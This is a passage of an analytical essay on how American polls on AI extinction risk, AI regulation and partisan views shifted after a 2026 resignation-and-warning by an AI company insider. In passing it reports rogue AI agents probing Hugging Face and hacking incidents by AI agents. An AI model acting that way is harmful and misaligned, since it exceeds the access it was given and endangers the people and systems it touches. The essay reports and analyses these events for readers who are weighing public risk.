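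President Trump dismissed the warnings about existential risk. He opposed slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage.

This week in September is the best evidence so far that one public warning can lead other insiders to speak out, though only Hubinger's response is good evidence of this. He was answering Coxon directly, and he conceded something his employer had an obvious interest in playing down. Christiano's statement also announced a new job, which he must have arranged earlier, so he might have spoken that week anyway. Hinton had been giving similar warnings for three years. Amodei may have been preparing his essay for some time, and Altman and Musk had reasons of their own to respond to a competitor.

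### Why the polls before and after can't be subtracted

Pollsters asked Americans about AI and extinction before and after Coxon resigned, but rarely repeated a question. Android Central covered an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll in which 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In June 2026, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that 27% of voters thought extinction was likely. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered a May poll about the pace of development.

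At least five national polls followed the resignation. The first was Politico's, conducted by Public First, a London polling company that shares its name with the American political group. Gold (2026) reported another for Semafor in *The public wants a say in AI development*. CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. AP-NORC, a research centre that works with the Associated Press, conducted the last poll.

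| Poll | Question, in outline | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Before 8 September** | | |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Is AI likely to destroy humanity? | 53% likely |
| Economist/YouGov, May 2026 | Is AI development moving too fast? | 71% too fast |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | What are your top two issues? | 6% included AI |
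| **After 8 September** | | |
| Politico, 13–15 September | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| Semafor report, published 16 September | Is AI moving too fast? | Half said yes |
| CBS, published 18 September | Do you worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people? | Most did |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |
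| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |

Differences between the polls' questions probably explain why belief that AI would destroy humanity seemed to halve between October and June, then more than double by the middle of September. Someone who shares Hinton's estimate of 10% would not call extinction likely, and so would fall outside The Argument's 27%. But without changing their mind, they could easily call it a moderate or significant risk, which would put them in Politico's 63%, and tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned.

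Subtracting June's figure from September's therefore gives a mixture of two things:

63 − 27 = effect of the different question + change in opinion

Calculating either term on the right requires asking one of the questions at both times. The first term could be very large, because the October and June polls differ by 26 points and both came before the warnings. The samples also differ, since The Argument interviewed registered voters and Politico interviewed adults in general.

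The same arithmetic can even make it look as if the warnings reassured people. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast would have fallen from 71% in May to 64% in late September, or to 50% using the poll Semafor reported. Support for a pause also falsely appears to have fallen. FLI (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers had proved AI safe. In Politico's poll, 48% wanted a pause, but respondents could instead choose to continue for the sake of AI's benefits, and 31% did.

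Many people also hold these opinions loosely. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 14% must have called both likely. Both could happen, for example if people used an AI less intelligent than humans to design a plague, but probably few respondents had thought through such a scenario before the poll.

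### Questions that pollsters repeated

Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% said it would do more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In September, after the most widely read extinction warning in years, the figure was 53%, which Quinnipiac called "little changed".

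This is a fair comparison, though it may miss the effect that matters. A reader who decides that AI might kill everyone in 2030 can still expect it to be useful at work. Similarly, Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that people's daily worry barely changed after the open letters. The Quinnipiac result shows that the September warnings did not make Americans more negative about AI in general, but it doesn't show whether they made extinction seem more likely.

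In 2023, YouGov asked more than 20,000 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In 2025, YouGov found that concern had risen since March of that year. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives (45% to 44%).

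That is a large change among liberals, but the same period also included better models, hacking by AI agents and several rounds of warnings. The series is useful only if the wording stays fixed. In another survey, YouGov replaced "AI" with "a technology", and 41% were concerned. Anyone who fears that AI will end the human race also fears that a technology will, so the broader question should have produced a figure at least as high as a question about AI asked at the same time. Respondents may not think of AI unless the question names it.

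Other repeated poll questions confirm that Americans were turning against AI before Coxon wrote anything. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI became less favorable in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults. Because concern was already rising, the September polls would have looked alarming even if nobody had resigned.

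Some of the rise may still date from September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, describes a recent increase in concern. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed the same week's warnings. Both would reflect the hacking stories as well as the resignation. On the day Politico released its poll, The Express Tribune reported that rogue OpenAI agents had probed Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, two months before a major hack. Quinnipiac's introduction to its results also mentioned "recent warnings about rogue AI agents" but did not mention Coxon.

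The best remaining test would be to repeat the questions that the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked about 1,300 Americans in February and March and a similar number in June and July. Both waves came before the resignation, so a later wave could show whether opinion departed from the earlier trend. Even then, the effect of the warnings would be hard to separate from that of the hacking incidents unless the pollsters also asked respondents whether they had heard of each.

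### Republicans, Democrats and President Trump

If voters follow their party's leaders, Trump's dismissal should have made Republicans less worried or less willing to support safety rules. The first check, almost immediately afterwards, was *Trump and AI*, a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September. Asked for their top priority on AI, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety, while 18% of Republicans chose innovation.

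The document, *Trump and AI* (2026), names no pollster. Its description of the method closely matches the one in *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June poll, which also had 1,007 respondents. But FLI's *AI Principles* (2026) describes its method in nearly the same words, so the match doesn't establish who ran the survey. Both groups campaign for regulation, so the September survey is best treated like a campaign group's poll, although its question about safety was short and had no obvious slant.

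Assuming the same numbers of Democrats (362) and Republicans (339) as in AIPI's June poll, the margin of error for the 7-point gap is

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 362 + 0.73 × 0.27 / 339) ≈ 0.063, or 6.3 points.

Widening it to allow for weighting, as with the June poll, gives about 8 points, so the gap could be due to chance in who answered.

The gap between Democrats and Republicans is also about the same size as in earlier polls. Fox News had reported that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In a Gallup poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans had favored keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Other questions in September produced much wider gaps.

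| Poll | View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, before September | Protect the public rather than promote innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Gallup, before September | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Politico, 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Politico, 13–15 September | Pause development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
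| *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September | Safety is the priority | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

The last column is weak evidence that the parties split within a fortnight of Trump's remarks, because the later polls used different questions. A Republican who sees a moderate risk counts as worried in Politico's poll but not in YouGov's, which includes only those who answer "very serious". The subjects of the questions explain more of the pattern than the dates do. Democrats and Republicans differ modestly when asked to weigh safety against innovation or speed, and much more when asked how serious the danger is or whether AI is moving too fast.

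YouGov's repeated question about AI ending humanity suggests that the gap between liberals and conservatives is real but older than the September remarks. Liberals were slightly less concerned than conservatives in 2023 and 17 points more concerned in 2026. Conservatives did not become less concerned, whereas Republican belief in climate change fell as Democratic belief rose. But the polling can't rule out that conservatives would have become more concerned if politicians they trust hadn't played down the danger.

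Trump's supporters had not adopted his view of AI by mid-September. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. 42% of Republicans said Trump cared more about innovation, and 28% said he cared more about safety. So some of the Republicans who want safety first apparently believe that Trump does too. If they learn otherwise, they may change their minds about him or about AI. The evidence on climate change suggests that a good number would change their minds about AI.

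His main argument has limited appeal outside his party. In an AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults said competing with China should be an extremely or very important goal for the government's handling of AI, though Republicans cared more about it than Democrats did. About eight in ten adults said the same of keeping AI under human control, including most Democrats and most Republicans.

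Neither party had won the public's trust on AI, either. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll on 15 September. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their side was better equipped. Voters who trust neither party on an issue have no clear cue to follow, which may be why support for safety rules has stayed so even.

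### Whether the warnings advertised AI

Serazio's charge that extinction warnings are a sales pitch can mean that the speakers don't believe what they say, or that the warnings sell AI whether or not the speakers are sincere.

Coxon is hard to accuse of insincerity. He resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. Hubinger's admission that the company had no plan would also make poor advertising. None of this clears the chief executives, who do profit when investors think AI is powerful.

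Most Americans don't seem to share the suspicion, even about executives. When Politico's pollster asked about AI leaders who warn that the technology could ultimately kill humanity, about half of respondents thought these leaders believed what they were saying, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important. In 2023, Rethink Priorities did not find this suspicion among the themes in people's reasons for disagreeing with the extinction statement. The difference doesn't show that the suspicion has spread, because those people gave reasons in their own words, whereas Politico's pollster suggested the marketing explanation to respondents.

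Thinking a person sincere is different from trusting them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. If both polls describe the same public, then at least

50 + 74 − 100 = 24%

of Americans believe that AI leaders mean their warnings and still don't trust them. This is a perfectly reasonable position. A man who says his own factory might explode may be telling the truth, and his neighbours would still want somebody else to inspect it. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. FLI's 2025 survey similarly placed technology companies fourth among the bodies that people wanted to decide how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientists.

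Low trust limits what an executive's warning can achieve. People who distrust the executive may accept the danger but reject the proposed remedy, especially if it is a standards body that the companies design themselves. Coxon has less of this problem because he no longer works for a company with a product to sell.

Whatever the motive behind them, the warnings have not made the general public keener on AI. The share expecting it to do more harm than good stayed above half. But investors and governments matter more here, because they decide how fast companies can build, and they may hear "superhuman systems" as a reason to spend. On 16 September The Express Tribune carried a report that OpenAI was eyeing a $1.2 trillion funding round, so the week's warnings had evidently not scared investors away. There is no sign that the warnings attracted them either, since AI companies were raising enormous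 sums long before. Trump treated AI as an economic and technological priority both before and after the warnings.

The founding of OpenAI, which involved technologists and donors, remains the best evidence that warnings can draw people into building AI. To test whether warnings still have this effect, researchers could show an extinction warning to a random half of a group of investors or officials, then ask the whole group how much they would spend on AI. Repeated public polls can't show this.

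### What followed in politics

Before September, voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue. The Argument found that 27% of voters thought extinction likely, and that 25% thought so but did not list AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Among other voters, about 4 in 73, or 5%, listed AI in their top two. These figures are approximate because of rounding.

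Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, thinks this could change quickly if a danger voters see as theoretical becomes real. He compares it to abortion, where polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not show how much the decision would hurt Republicans. A viral resignation is not that kind of event, because nothing in most people's lives changed on 9 September.

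The September polls can't show whether AI became a more important issue to the public. Eight in ten people told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control is highly important, but they were judging goals within AI policy, not weighing AI against the cost of living. Midterm candidates that autumn talked mostly about more immediate harms.

Coxon also gave alarmed readers little idea of what they could do. Forlini complained in Fortune that he failed to answer the essential question of what people were supposed to do. In Witte's terms, the post described a threat without a remedy. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the AP-NORC story, brought up the *Terminator* films and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." He is only one person, and he was more worried about his job, but his comment illustrates the problem.

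In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), most voters wanted new regulations and said that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks of AI seriously enough. Large majorities had wanted regulation since at least 2022, but the complaint about seriousness gives politicians a clearer reason to think they could lose votes by not acting.

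The most far-reaching bill of the month, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't have caused it, though it may have brought the bill more attention.

The companies announced a response, but verifying it was harder. On 15 September The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working to create an AI standards body. Their leaders had called for a slowdown, but that did not commit any company to slow down alone. Anthropic kept developing AI quickly and released new models on 9 November. That same month METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Amodei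 could reply that a company that slows down alone gives its competitors the lead. That argument strengthens the case for binding rules and makes a voluntary promise less valuable.

Also on 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A president who dismisses the danger can therefore have more effect on an international agreement than on American public opinion, because his view had so far persuaded few Americans.

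Two weeks later, on 23 November, the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The signers of the Paris Call had not agreed to this. Neither Guterres nor the signers could stop a company from training a more powerful model.
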